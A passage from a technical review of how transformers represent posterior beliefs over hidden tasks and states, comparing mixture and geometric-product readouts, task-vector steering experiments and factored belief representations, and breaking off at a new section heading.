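The processes in the 2024 study had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, while language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. Storing a full belief over N states takes N − 1 dimensions. Shai and colleagues expect that any realistic process, even a board game, would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so the network would have to compress the belief. It could, for example, keep separate beliefs about separate parts of the hidden state.

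Later studies have moved to larger settings. For example, *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) recovers beliefs about an eight-state variable hidden in generated documents. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) decodes beliefs from pretrained language models. In one of these models, OLMo-2-1B, the output does not respond as expected even when the whole residual stream is replaced.

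All of these experiments depend on knowing the hidden process, because the regression needs exact beliefs as its target. For ordinary text, nobody has a list of the hidden states. Wentworth and Lorell doubt that it would be easy to find the fractal directly and infer the process from it, because even in the Mess3 network the pattern is so noisy that its self-similarity would be hard to detect without knowing what to look for.

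## From belief weights to an averaged prediction to logits

A network that holds a posterior in its residual stream must still compute each hypothesis's prediction for the next token, average those predictions using the posterior as weights, and convert the average into logits. Yan and colleagues describe a transformer that does this and test whether trained networks use the same representation. When they change the posterior weights inside those networks, the output changes roughly as a mixture would, but a weighted geometric product would have fit the results almost as well.

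### A lookup, an average and a logarithm

Suppose there are K latent tasks and V tokens, and the next token depends only on the task and the current token, a. Yan and colleagues assume that at some layer the residual stream at position t is

h_t = μ_t + Σ α_k θ_k + ν_a

Here α_k is the posterior probability of task k, and θ_k is its *task vector*, a direction that represents the task. The vector ν_a represents the current token, and μ_t depends only on the position.

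They then add two transformer blocks and use only the MLP in each. The first MLP has one hidden unit for every pair of a task and a token. The unit for task i and token j computes

ReLU(α_i + [j = a] − 1)

where [j = a] is 1 if j is the current token and 0 otherwise, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero.

If j is the current token, the ones cancel and the unit outputs α_i, because a probability is never negative. If j is any other token, the input is α_i − 1, which is never positive, so the output is zero. For a given current token, no unit's input changes sign as the belief weights vary, so each ReLU stays on one linear piece and the layer is exactly linear in those weights. Each unit also stores the distribution that its task predicts after its token. Multiplying each distribution by its unit's output and adding the results gives the mixture.

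For example, suppose there are two tokens, x and y, and two tasks, A and B, with posterior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The current token is x.

| Hidden unit | Input to the ReLU | Output | Stored probabilities of x and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, token x | 0.7 + 1 − 1 | 0.7 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Task B, token x | 0.3 + 1 − 1 | 0.3 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Task A, token y | 0.7 + 0 − 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Task B, token y | 0.3 + 0 − 1 | 0 | 0.6, 0.4 |

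The sum is 0.7 × (0.9, 0.1) + 0.3 × (0.2, 0.8) = (0.69, 0.31). The same MLP subtracts the task and token vectors, so the stream now holds the mixture's probabilities plus μ_t.

The second MLP replaces each probability with a piecewise-linear approximation of its logarithm. In the example, the logarithms are −0.371 and −1.171. The unembedding outputs them as logits and does not use μ_t. The softmax then exponentiates them, which returns (0.69, 0.31). If each logarithm is off by at most η, each probability is off by at most e^(2η) − 1. For probabilities of at least 0.01, about two dozen segments per token keep the error below roughly 0.01.

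The order of averaging and taking logs determines which rule the network follows. If the lookup stored each task's log-probabilities instead, the first MLP would output their weighted average. The softmax would turn that into the weighted geometric product, which is (0.754, 0.246) in the example. *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) derives the same rule for any network that carries a blend of two inputs linearly to the logits. The geometric product needs no second MLP, so it takes less computation. If the difference between the rules hardly affects the training loss, a network might never learn the extra step.

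Attention can do the averaging in place of the first MLP. In D'Angelo and Flammarion's construction, the hypotheses differ in which earlier token influences the next one. The last layer's attention weights are the estimated probabilities of these hypotheses, so the head outputs a weighted average of the hidden states at the corresponding positions.

### When the construction works

Yan and colleagues prove their theorem for a transformer without normalisation, although the networks they train have it. Normalisation could disrupt the lookup, which relies on an exact threshold. If a normalisation step divided the stream in the example by 1.25 and nothing else changed, the two active units would output 0.36 and 0.04, so weights of 70% and 30% would become 90% and 10%. A network could learn to compensate for a constant divisor, but the divisor in actual normalisation varies with the context.

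The theorem also requires every task to give every token at least some minimum probability, because the logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero. The rotation task of Dalal and colleagues breaks this condition, since a rotation allows only one output. Their trained transformers still came very close to the mixture, so a network can approximate the mixture even when the condition fails.

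The remaining conditions concern the network's size. The first MLP needs K × V hidden units, and the task and token vectors must be linearly independent, so the residual stream needs at least K + V dimensions. With three tasks and six tokens, that means 18 hidden units and nine dimensions. The trained networks have 512 hidden units and 128 dimensions.

Language models fall far short of the second condition. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) notes that the vocabulary is commonly much larger than the width of the stream. For example, a model with 2.8 billion parameters in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) has a 2,560-dimensional stream, while vocabularies exceed 50,000 tokens. The lookup would also require 50 million hidden units in a single layer for even 1,000 latent tasks.

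This shows that a language model can't use this construction, but a smaller one might exist. Yan and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the smallest possible.

A narrow stream imposes a limit that no construction can avoid. If we list a model's log-probabilities for many contexts as the rows of a matrix, its rank is at most the width of the stream plus one, a standard result that *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) sets out. This limit can restrict mixtures more than geometric products. For a fixed current token, the logits of every weighted geometric product are combinations of the same K vectors, one for each task, but the logits of a mixture can lie outside the space those vectors span.

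In the three-token example from the start, two hypotheses each favour a different outer token and give the middle one the same probability. In a weighted geometric product, the middle token's logit is 0.05 below the average of the other two, whatever the weights. In the mixture, this difference is 0.05 when one hypothesis is certain and 1.62 when both are equally probable. The network needs an extra direction in its logits to express this change.

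*on\'ona* (2026) gives a similar example with two output tables, a one-dimensional hidden state and three tokens. Averaging the two tables' probabilities after the softmax produces log-probabilities of rank 3, while a single softmax allows at most rank 2. Averaging the tables with fixed weights before the softmax keeps the rank within that limit.

It is less clear how much the limit matters for real text. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* estimates next-token distributions from training data and finds that logits of rank 2,560 can approximate the sampled distributions well. The trained model fit them less closely than that rank allows, so something other than the rank limit caused much of its error. Whether the approximation stays good for a larger sample is an open question.

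Since the theorem covers only what a transformer can express, we need measurements on trained networks to see what training produces.

### Task vectors in trained networks

Yan and colleagues trained transformers on biased dice, linear regression and Markov chains, each with three latent tasks. They drew the die biases and the rows of the Markov transition matrices uniformly from the probability distributions over six outcomes. The dice and Markov networks have six layers, and the regression network has 16.

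Each task vector is the average hidden state late in many sequences from one task, minus the average over all three tasks. This calculation uses only contexts long enough to identify the task, and it never uses the posterior. Checking whether hidden states in shorter contexts fall between the task vectors in proportion to the posterior therefore tests a real prediction. In other experiments, by contrast, the regression that recovers belief states is fitted to the posterior directly.

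The assumed form of the stream fit well at the end of long contexts. In the last layer, the task and the current token explained all but 0.4% of the variance for dice and all but 0.5% for Markov chains. For regression, the unexplained share was between 4% and 8.4% in the reported layers.

For shorter contexts, they fitted a weighted average of the task vectors to the hidden state, using non-negative weights that add up to one. In most layers and positions, this fit explained nearly all of the variance. The main exception was the last two layers of the Markov network, where the share of variance explained levelled off at 0.60 and 0.52.

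The fitted weights tracked the exact posterior in all three experiments. In the middle of the Markov network, the average Hellinger distance between them was 0.11, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Random vectors of the same length gave 0.61. A linear map from the fitted weights explained 98% of the variation in the posterior, compared with 16% for random vectors. Yan and colleagues also recovered nearly the same task vectors without task labels, by removing the effect of the current token and clustering the hidden states. Their controls replaced the vectors and kept the same network, so the results don't show how well an untrained network would do.

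To explain the poor fit in the late Markov layers, they regressed the hidden states on the task, the current token and the network's own output logits. Together these explained 92% to 97% of the variance in every layer. The logits accounted for about 5% of the variance that the task and the token left unexplained in the first two layers, and for 86% in the last. The task's share of the variance that the token and the logits left unexplained peaked at about 71% in the middle layers and fell to about 42% in the last.

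This pattern fits the construction, in which belief weights come first and logits last, but any network has to produce logits at the end, including one that computes a product. The construction also predicts an intermediate stage where the stream holds the averaged probabilities, before the network takes their logarithm. The regression included logits but not probabilities, so it couldn't detect this stage.

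### Steering the weights

The interventions provide stronger evidence that the network uses these weights. At a chosen layer, Yan and colleagues removed the part of the hidden state that lies in the space of the task vectors and replaced it with an average of the task vectors under randomly drawn weights. They left the rest of the hidden state unchanged, ran the remaining layers, and compared the output with the exact mixture for the new weights.

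| Difference from the target mixture | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Dice (KL divergence in nats) | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Markov chains (KL divergence in nats) | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Regression (root mean squared error) | 2.8 | 1.1 |

The steering is less precise for regression than it might appear from the table. The target predictions would typically have a standard deviation of about 1.7 with weight vectors and inputs drawn as in this experiment, so an error of 1.1 is still large.

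The controls rule out several simpler explanations. In the Markov network, steering with random vectors barely changed the error, which stayed at 0.223. Swapping two task vectors gave an error of 0.143, and assigning all three to the wrong tasks gave 0.198. Both versions use the same plane, so the individual task vectors matter, not only the plane they span.

Another control tested whether the network selects only the most heavily weighted task. Predicting from that task alone gave an error of 0.092 in the Markov experiment, compared with 0.062 for steering. Single-task predictions were accurate when one task had nearly all the weight but poor when the weights were balanced. Steering worked across the whole range of weights, so the network combines the tasks in some graded way.

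Yan and colleagues made these edits while several layers of computation remained, so the experiment avoids the main weakness of the Mess3 interventions.

### Predictions for unfamiliar tasks

A network that could only reweight its training tasks would fail on new ones. To study how networks handle new tasks, Yan and colleagues drew 90% of training sequences from three major tasks and 10% from a pool of up to 1,024 minor tasks. When the pool was large, the networks also predicted well on tasks outside the training set, and their predictions resembled those of a Bayesian predictor with a broad prior. That predictor uses smoothed token counts for dice, ridge regression for linear regression and smoothed transition counts for Markov chains.

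The transition to this second mode resembles the task-diversity threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. In the Markov experiment, the transition depended mostly on how much data the network received per minor task. When each minor task kept the same share of the data, the network stayed in the retrieval mode with up to 256 minor tasks.

The second mode uses a different part of the residual stream. Yan and colleagues searched outside the space of the task and token vectors for a few directions that mattered for the minor tasks. They then suppressed either these directions or the task vectors and measured how much of the benefit from context disappeared.

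| Share of the benefit from context lost | Dice | Regression | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vectors suppressed, major tasks | 211% | 84% | 132% |
| Task vectors suppressed, new tasks | 12% | −1% | 13% |
| Other directions suppressed, major tasks | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Other directions suppressed, new tasks | 96% | 85% | 100% |

Some losses exceed 100% because the intervention subtracts more than the whole component, which can leave predictions worse than without context. Suppressing random directions caused losses of about 3% or less on new tasks.

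The search covered only directions orthogonal to the task vectors, so this table can't show that the network learned an orthogonal arrangement. An unrestricted search in the Markov network provides better evidence. From the third layer onwards, the direction that mattered most for new tasks overlapped with the task vectors no more than a random direction would. Early in training, the overlap was five to nine times the chance level, so training produced the separation.

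These directions mostly encode statistics of the context. In the last layer of the dice network, token frequencies explained about 88% of the variation along them. For Markov chains, transition frequencies explained about 75%.

When both modes are present, an ideal predictor would also estimate the probability that the sequence came from a major task and use it to weight an average of the two modes' predictions. Yan and colleagues compare the networks with each mode separately, so we don't know whether the networks average the two predictions, combine their logits or switch between them.

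### Bracket strings

The task-vector description failed in a fourth experiment, where the latent task was a balanced string of 20 brackets that Yan and colleagues scattered among random tokens. The exact sequence of brackets seen so far explained about 97% of the variation in the hidden states. The number of brackets still open, a natural summary of that sequence, explained at most 42%, which suggests that the network kept more than this count. A probe that first reduced the hidden state to two dimensions identified, with 98.6% accuracy, which of 35 possible seven-bracket sequences had appeared.

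Yan and colleagues conclude that no compact belief state forms in this case. They attribute this to the fact that the next bracket can depend on the whole sequence of earlier ones, however long. For Markov chains that depend on up to the last ten tokens, most of their results still held once they took those tokens into account.

The network could still be Bayesian despite this failure. If the training set contains only some of the possible strings, two sequences with the same number of open brackets can be compatible with different training strings, so a Bayesian predictor would have to distinguish them. The experiment shows that a network can keep the relevant evidence without storing it as a weighted average of task vectors, so a search for task vectors could miss a posterior that is present in another form.

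### Whether steering separates a mixture from a product

Yan and colleagues compare the steered output with the mixture, the unsteered output, the single most likely task, and versions with the wrong task vectors. They do not compare it with a weighted geometric product. This omission matters because the mixture and the product often give similar predictions.

For example, one die might have probabilities (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and another the mirror image, which favours the last face. With equal weights, the mixture gives the two favoured faces 0.3 each and the others 0.1 each. The geometric product gives the favoured faces 0.264 each and the others 0.118 each. The KL divergence between these predictions is about 0.01 nats, a third of the error that remained after steering in the dice experiment.

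The mixture and the geometric product can differ more when the dice are more heavily biased. If the favoured face has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.02 each, the divergence is about 0.08 nats. For three dice drawn at random as in the experiment, with weights drawn uniformly, it averages roughly 0.03 nats. A network that computed the geometric product perfectly should therefore show an error of about 0.03 nats against the mixture, and Yan and colleagues measured an error of about that size. For Markov chains, the expected difference is also about 0.03 nats, and the measured error was 0.06. The exact figures depend on which tasks they drew, but errors of this size can't rule out that the network computes the product.

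The regression experiment can't distinguish the mixture from the product, because both give the same mean. The training loss doesn't distinguish them either, because the task is uncertain mostly at the start of each sequence, so the product would add very little to the average loss.

Prompts that mix two tasks raise a similar problem. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (*Everything Everywhere All at Once*, 2024) trained a GPT-2-style transformer to copy one of eight characters. In each training prompt, every example copied from the same position. When they then gave it prompts with examples of two positions, the probabilities of the two answers roughly followed the proportions of the examples. An even mix gave each answer a probability of about 0.5.

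This looks like averaging, but Xiong and colleagues did not measure the weights inside the network. Suppose each task gives its own answer a probability of 0.99 and the other task's answer 0.001. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a mixture would favour the first task's answer by about 70 to 30, and a geometric product would favour it by about 94 to 6. But a geometric product with weights of 0.56 and 0.44 would also favour it by about 70 to 30. An experiment can identify the rule only if it sets or measures the weights independently of the output.

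Controlling a blend at the input is not enough either. Backour averaged word embeddings inside a question and asked large language models about the result. When the blend was half a red thing, a quarter a green one and a quarter a blue one, the models answered "red" with a probability of 99.5%. If the layers carried the blend linearly and only the softmax distorted it, each word would have to favour its own colour by about 24 nats to produce that probability. Backour shows that the layers distort the blend too. Such inputs never occur in training, though, so the result doesn't show how a model treats uncertainty it has inferred from context.

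A decisive experiment needs tasks on which the two rules clearly disagree. *Grounded Decoding* (2026), which combines a language model's predictions under two prompts, notes that the rules treat a token differently when one prediction gives it a high probability and the other gives it almost none. Suppose die A gives face 1 a probability of 0.87, face 2 a probability of 0.09 and each other face 0.01. Die B has the same probabilities, but with those of faces 1 and 6 swapped.

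| Rule and weights of A and B | Face 1 | Face 2 | Face 6 | Each other face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.440 | 0.090 | 0.440 | 0.010 |
| Geometric product, 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.304 | 0.294 | 0.304 | 0.033 |
| Mixture, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.784 | 0.090 | 0.096 | 0.010 |
| Geometric product, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.804 | 0.130 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

With equal weights, the mixture and the product differ by 0.18 nats, about six times the error that remained in the dice experiment. Face 2 is more than three times as probable under the product as under the mixture. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the clearest difference is in face 6, which is about four times as probable under the mixture.

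The experimenter would train a network on such dice, steer the weights at a middle layer and compare the output with both rules. It would help to report the individual probabilities as well as the KL divergence, because imprecise steering adds error under either rule. One could also fit a family of rules that contains both. For weights w_k, consider predictions proportional to

(Σ w_k p_k^r)^(1/r)

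This is the mixture when r = 1, and it becomes the weighted geometric product as r approaches zero. Estimates of r near one across many weights would be much stronger evidence for averaging than a low error in a comparison with only the mixture.

The dice are a limited test because a few rolls usually reveal which die is in use. The network might memorise the right output for those few early contexts, and later rolls would provide little training signal for averaging. Two Markov chains could avoid this if they were almost identical except after one rare token, where their predictions differed as sharply as those of the dice in the table. The other tokens would provide only weak evidence, so the posterior would often still be uncertain when the rare token appeared. Training would then penalise the wrong rule in many different contexts, and steering would create states similar to ones the network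 had already encountered.

A first check would be simple and could use the existing networks. Yan and colleagues have published their code, and their experiment provides the weights, the individual predictions and the steered outputs. Comparing those outputs with the geometric product as well as the mixture would show which is closer, and whether the difference is large enough to trust. The levelling-off experiment on hidden common causes needs the same comparison.

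## When the model keeps separate beliefs about separate parts

So far, each posterior has been a single list of probabilities, with one entry for each task or hidden state. If the hidden state has several parts, such as the language of a text and its topic, a complete list needs an entry for every combination. A network could save space by keeping a separate belief about each part. The overall belief is then the product of the separate ones, and adding logits can be exactly the right way to turn it into a prediction. But separate beliefs can't represent how the parts are linked.

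### Joint and factored beliefs

Suppose a process has two hidden switches, each on or off. A *joint representation* holds the probability of each of the four combinations. It takes three dimensions, because the four probabilities add up to one. A *factored representation* holds only the probability that each switch is on, which takes two dimensions. Placing these at right angles lets the network change one belief without affecting the other.

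If the switches are independent and are on with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, multiplying gives the four joint probabilities: 0.42 for both on, 0.28 for only the first on, 0.18 for only the second on, and 0.12 for both off. A joint belief that equals the product of the separate beliefs is called a *product state*, and the factored representation can store it without losing any information.

With N parts, or factors, whose states take d₁, …, d_N dimensions before normalisation, the two representations need

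joint: d₁ · d₂ · … · d_N − 1

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

Five three-dimensional factors need 242 dimensions jointly and 10 when factored. For ten such factors, the numbers are 59,048 and 20.

The product states form a curved surface inside the joint space. With five factors, ten numbers are enough to specify a point on this surface, but the surface spans all 242 dimensions of the space. So even when the factors are independent and both representations contain the same information, we can tell them apart by counting the directions in which a network's activations vary.

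### When factoring loses nothing

For a factored belief to stay exact, each new token has to turn one product state into another. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, show that this happens when the update matrix for every token w splits into one matrix per factor:

T⁽ʷ⁾ = T₁⁽ʷ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ʷ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ T_N⁽ʷ⁾

The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of the joint matrix is a product of one entry from each factor's matrix. A Bayesian predictor can then update its belief about each factor using only that factor's matrix. Shai and colleagues call such factors *conditionally independent* because they are independent once we know the tokens.

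The beliefs can stay separate even when one factor influences another. Suppose every token shows a colour and a shape, and the colour affects how the hidden cause of the shape changes. An observer who sees the colour knows which rule applied, and can update the belief about the shape's cause without knowing what caused the colour. The same holds for longer chains of influence without loops. *From monoliths to modules* (2025) studies how to split processes into such modules.

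The belief also has to start as a product state. Shai and colleagues note that if it starts slightly correlated, repeated updates of this form generally bring it closer to a product state.

The condition fails when a token carries information about a combination of factors. For example, two independent switches may each be on with probability 0.5. A token that reveals only that they match makes them dependent, and the observer should then give "both on" and "both off" a probability of 0.5 each.

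### Five hidden factors behind 433 tokens

Shai and colleagues tested which representation transformers learn by training them on tokens that combine the outputs of five hidden processes. Three are versions of Mess3, which has three hidden states and three outputs. The other two are Bloch Walk processes, which have four outputs. A single quantum bit can generate a Bloch Walk, but no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can. Like Mess3, a Bloch Walk needs three dimensions to represent its state before normalisation.

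The outputs form 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations, and a start-of-sequence marker brings the vocabulary to 433 tokens. Each combination has its own arbitrary number, so the network has to learn from the statistics of the sequences that, say, tokens 17 and 203 include the same output from one of the processes.

The main network had four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream, and its training sequences were eight tokens long. In the simplest experiment, the five processes ran independently. A linear map recovered the beliefs about all five from the activations, but this would be possible with either a factored or a joint representation, because the belief about each process is a linear function of the joint belief. To tell the two apart, Shai and colleagues counted how many principal components, the directions of greatest variation, accounted for 95% of the variance in the last layer. A factored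 representation would need 10 components and a joint one 135, fewer than its 242 dimensions because some directions carry little variance. The network's activations needed about 100 before training and 11 afterwards.

A 120-dimensional stream is too small to hold the full joint representation, so it matters more that networks with up to 480 dimensions also learned the factored one. Sequences of 33 and 101 tokens gave similar results.

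Shai and colleagues also varied the outputs of one process at a time while holding the other four fixed, which isolates the directions representing each factor. After training, the factors took up 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 together, so they shared few directions. The two main directions for each factor were nearly orthogonal to those for the others.

The dimension count in the last layer is weaker evidence than it appears, because this layer must also produce the logits. When the factors are independent, the correct log-probability of a token is a sum of one term per factor. As the context changes, these log-probabilities can vary in at most 12 dimensions, two for each Mess3 process and three for each Bloch Walk. A network that represented a joint belief in its middle layers and discarded it before the output could therefore have the same dimension count in its last layer.

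The token embeddings, at the input end of the network, also varied in only about 12 dimensions after training, and different directions separated the tokens by the output of different processes. The network had therefore split each token into its parts before the first layer. It is hard to see why it would then build a joint belief that wouldn't improve accuracy, although the dimension counts don't rule this out.

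In another experiment, the five processes formed a chain, with each process's output selecting the parameters of the next. For example, the output of the first Mess3 process determined whether the next one tended to stay in its current state or always moved to another. The processes were dependent but still conditionally independent, and the networks again used about ten dimensions.

The tendency to factor is not specific to attention, since recurrent networks also showed it, though more weakly. A simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions needed about 10 components, and one with 64 needed about 16. Even with 256 dimensions, enough for the joint belief, the pattern of variance was closer to the factored prediction.

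### What happens when noise links the factors

In the most informative experiment, Shai and colleagues swapped each token for a random one with probability ε. The observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, and this uncertainty links the factors, so the factored belief is no longer exact.

We can see why with the two switches. Suppose each is independently on with probability 0.5, and a genuine token shows the state of both, but half of all tokens are random. The next token shows both switches on. If it is genuine, both are on. If it is random, the observer has learned nothing, and each combination still has probability 0.25. The two explanations are equally probable, so averaging gives "both on" a probability of 0.625 and each other combination 0.125. Each switch is now on with probability 0.75, but multiplying these separate beliefs gives "both on" only 0.563 and "both off" 0.063, half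 its correct probability. The correct belief is a mixture of two product states, which is usually not a product state.

Shai and colleagues tried noise levels (ε) from 0.001 to 0.5. At every level they report, the number of dimensions the networks used fell to about ten within a few hundred training steps, as it had without noise, and then grew gradually. Up to ε = 0.05, the final result was close to the noiseless one. From 0.1 upwards, the final networks used noticeably more dimensions. Even at 0.5, the variance was still distributed more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

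They conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, meaning that training favours factoring even when it makes predictions less accurate. The networks found the factored solution first and improved on it later, which supports this conclusion. But it's less clear that training favours factoring itself. In the noiseless experiment, the activations briefly used fewer dimensions than even the factored representation needs. Training may simply begin with the few directions that reduce the loss most, and keeping separate beliefs is a good way to use them.

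The later growth is also ambiguous, because the logits would need extra dimensions even if the network's beliefs remained perfectly factored. Random replacement adds a small constant to every token's probability, and the logarithm of a product plus a constant doesn't split into a sum over factors. A more direct test would decode the correlations between factors from a middle layer and check whether they appear as the dimension count grows.

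Pretrained language models show a looser kind of factoring. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, gave ten models documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and changed topic every four. Linear probes could decode how many sentences had passed since each kind of change. For each count, Zhang and Marin-Llobet found the plane in the residual stream that best separated its values. Removing the language plane eliminated 84% of the probe's above-chance accuracy on the language count, while removing the topic plane eliminated only 1.6%.

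However, the two planes were not orthogonal. The smallest angle between them averaged 54°, compared with 80° for unrelated planes. Shifting the activations along the language plane changed the decoded count almost every time but had no consistent effect on whether the models continued in English or German. The text also leaves no uncertainty about these counts, so the experiment tests how models arrange several variables, not whether they hold a posterior over them.

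### Adding logits across factors

The additive readout suits a factored belief well. Suppose a token shows a colour and a shape, whose hidden causes are independent given the context s. Then

log P(colour, shape | s) = log P(colour | s) + log P(shape | s)

If one part of the residual stream supplies the logits for the colour and another supplies those for the shape, adding them gives the exact answer. The result is a product of experts in which each expert predicts a different part of the token.

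Each term is still the logarithm of a mixture. For example, the cause of the colour might have two possible states, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which produce red with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The probability of red is then 0.69. If the cause of the shape has two equally probable states, which produce a round shape with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the probability of round is 0.40. Multiplying the two results gives 0.276 for a red, round token, the same number as averaging over all four combinations of hidden states.

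With five three-state factors, a full mixture would average over 243 combinations. A factored network only has to average over three states for each of the five factors, take the logarithm of each average, and add the results. An output layer that adds logits can therefore produce a very large mixture with little computation, provided that the factors are independent and the network has already averaged within each one.

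The factoring experiments provide little evidence about that last condition. Their Mess3 tokens identify the hidden state less reliably than those in the 2024 study, so the logarithm of a token's probability is almost linear in the belief, off by at most 0.05 nats instead of 0.44. A network could skip the logarithm within each Mess3 factor, and so take a weighted geometric product there, with almost no increase in training loss.

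Adding logits is also right for independent evidence about a single outcome, as with the forecasters in the opening section. An image classifier could process an animal's ears and nose in parallel and add the log-odds from each. But if both cues depended on the same patch of fur, the sum would count that evidence twice.

Both uses of addition rely on independence in the data. The readout adds the logits whether or not that independence holds, so earlier layers have to account for any dependence.

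### Both or neither

Separate beliefs fail most clearly for two switches that always agree. If we don't know whether they are on or off, the correct joint belief, in the order off-off, off-on, on-off and on-on, is

(0.5, 0, 0, 0.5)

Each switch is on with probability 0.5. The product of these separate beliefs is

(0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)

Both separate beliefs are correct, but their product gives half of the probability to combinations that can't occur. A network that stores only the separate beliefs can't represent "both or neither", because independent switches would give it the same two numbers.

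Shai and colleagues show that the product of the separate beliefs is the product state closest to the true belief in KL divergence. Here the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the next token shows both switches, the expected loss is 0.69 nats with the joint belief and 1.39 nats with the factored one. If the next token shows only one switch, both beliefs predict it equally well, and the factored one does worse only when a later token shows the other switch. Even then, a transformer might avoid the error by attending to the earlier tokens that revealed the link.

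For two binary variables, one dimension beyond those for the separate beliefs is enough to represent the joint belief. The joint belief differs from the product of the separate beliefs by (1, −1, −1, 1) times the covariance of the variables. With more factors, there are more correlations to store. The joint belief over five three-state factors has 242 dimensions, of which 10 are for the separate beliefs, 40 for correlations between pairs, and 192 for correlations among three or more factors. A network could therefore add the most useful correlations without storing the whole joint belief, which would fit the gradual growth in the noise experiments.

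The failure also depends on how we divide the hidden state. A network could keep one belief about whether the switches agree and another about whether the first is on, instead of one belief for each switch. "Both or neither" is then a product state in which the switches certainly agree and the first is on with probability 0.5. Training could in principle find such a division if the same link held throughout the data, but this would be much harder if the links changed with the context.

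### Rival accounts of the whole sequence

Another solution is to keep several complete hypotheses, each with its own set of separate beliefs. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAMB*, built a memory of this kind for language-model agents, which have to act without seeing everything around them. The memory holds eight weighted hypotheses and combines their predictions about a set of facts y₁, …, y_Q as

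P(y₁, …, y_Q) = Σ w_k · P(y₁ | k) · … · P(y_Q | k)

where w_k is the weight of hypothesis k. In their example, a mug is in either a cabinet or a sink. Separate beliefs of 0.5 for each place imply a 25% chance that the mug is in both and a 25% chance that it is in neither. Two equally weighted hypotheses, each certain of one place, rule out both impossibilities.

The agent completed 92.5% of 200 household tasks in a text-based simulator within 30 actions. When Ding and colleagues retrained it without the separate hypotheses, it completed 86%. They built the separate hypotheses into the agent and trained it with the simulator's true states as labels, so the result shows that this structure is useful, but not that an ordinary transformer would learn it.

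If all the hypotheses agree about a fact, its probability factors out of the sum in the equation, and its logarithm becomes a separate term that an additive readout can add. Only the facts on which the hypotheses disagree have to stay inside the average.

This matters when each hypothesis is a complete account of how a sequence arises, because such hypotheses can disagree about many parts at once. Suppose two accounts are equally probable. Account A assigns probability 0.9 to red and 0.9 to round, while account B assigns probability 0.9 to blue and 0.9 to square.

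| | Red, round | Red, square | Blue, round | Blue, square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of the accounts | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Separate predictions of colour and shape | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weighted geometric product of the accounts | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Colour and shape are independent within each account, but uncertainty about which account is correct makes them dependent. While the accounts remain equally probable, predicting colour and shape separately loses 0.22 nats per token, and so does averaging the accounts' log-probabilities.

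Treating the accounts themselves as independent factors would not work either, since exactly one of them is true. If a network held a separate yes-or-no belief about each of ten equally probable accounts, the product of these beliefs would give only a 39% probability that exactly one is true. The remaining probability would go to none or several being true. The weights of rival accounts have to add up to one, so raising one means lowering others.

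*The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai, 2026) studies the case where one of several sources generates an entire sequence. The full belief is the posterior probability of each source multiplied by the belief about the hidden state within that source. The numbers of states add instead of multiplying, so five alternative sources with three states each have 15 possible states, and a belief over them needs 14 dimensions. A joint belief about five such processes running at the same time needs 242. Compressing beliefs about a few alternative sources can therefore save a network far fewer dimensions than factoring its beliefs about simultaneous parts.

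To test this, Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences that were each drawn from one of two Mess3 processes, chosen with equal probability. The processes used the same three tokens but had different parameters. On new contexts, a linear map from the activations explained about 98.5% of the variation in the five-dimensional belief, compared with 45% for an untrained network. The logits for three tokens vary in only two dimensions, so they can't explain this result, though they might for a single Mess3 process. Ray and colleagues did not intervene on the belief, so it remains unclear whether the network uses it to compute a weighted average of the two processes' predictions. They note that the representation emerged most cleanly when the network's initial weights were small.

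This gives some reason to expect that networks treat rival explanations differently from independent parts, even though they neglected links between parts early in training in the noise experiments. In those experiments, whether one token was genuine didn't affect whether the next one was, so tracking the explanation helped prediction only briefly. When the source stays the same for a whole document, every token provides evidence about it, and knowing the source improves many later predictions.

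Ray and colleagues expect networks to combine the two arrangements, with weights over the possible sources and factored beliefs within each. If so, finding separate subspaces for colour and shape would not be evidence against a mixture. An experimenter could test for a mixture by training a network on tokens like those in the table, with data that leave the correct account uncertain for long enough, and then setting the network's internal weights on the accounts equal. A network that averages the accounts' probabilities would give a red, square token a probability of 0.09. One that combines their log-probabilities, or predicts colour and shape separately, would give it 0.25.

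## Evidence from pretrained language models

Nobody knows which hidden processes generate natural text, so we can't calculate the exact posterior for an ordinary paragraph and compare it with a language model's activations or output. Researchers instead plant a hidden variable in the text, search for the geometry that a belief would have, measure how the output changes as evidence accumulates, or put a small inference problem with a known answer in the prompt. These studies give fairly good evidence that language models hold graded weights over hypotheses. But the models' predictions often differ from the Bayesian ones, and none of the experiments distinguishes a mixture from a weighted geometric product.

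### A variable planted in the text

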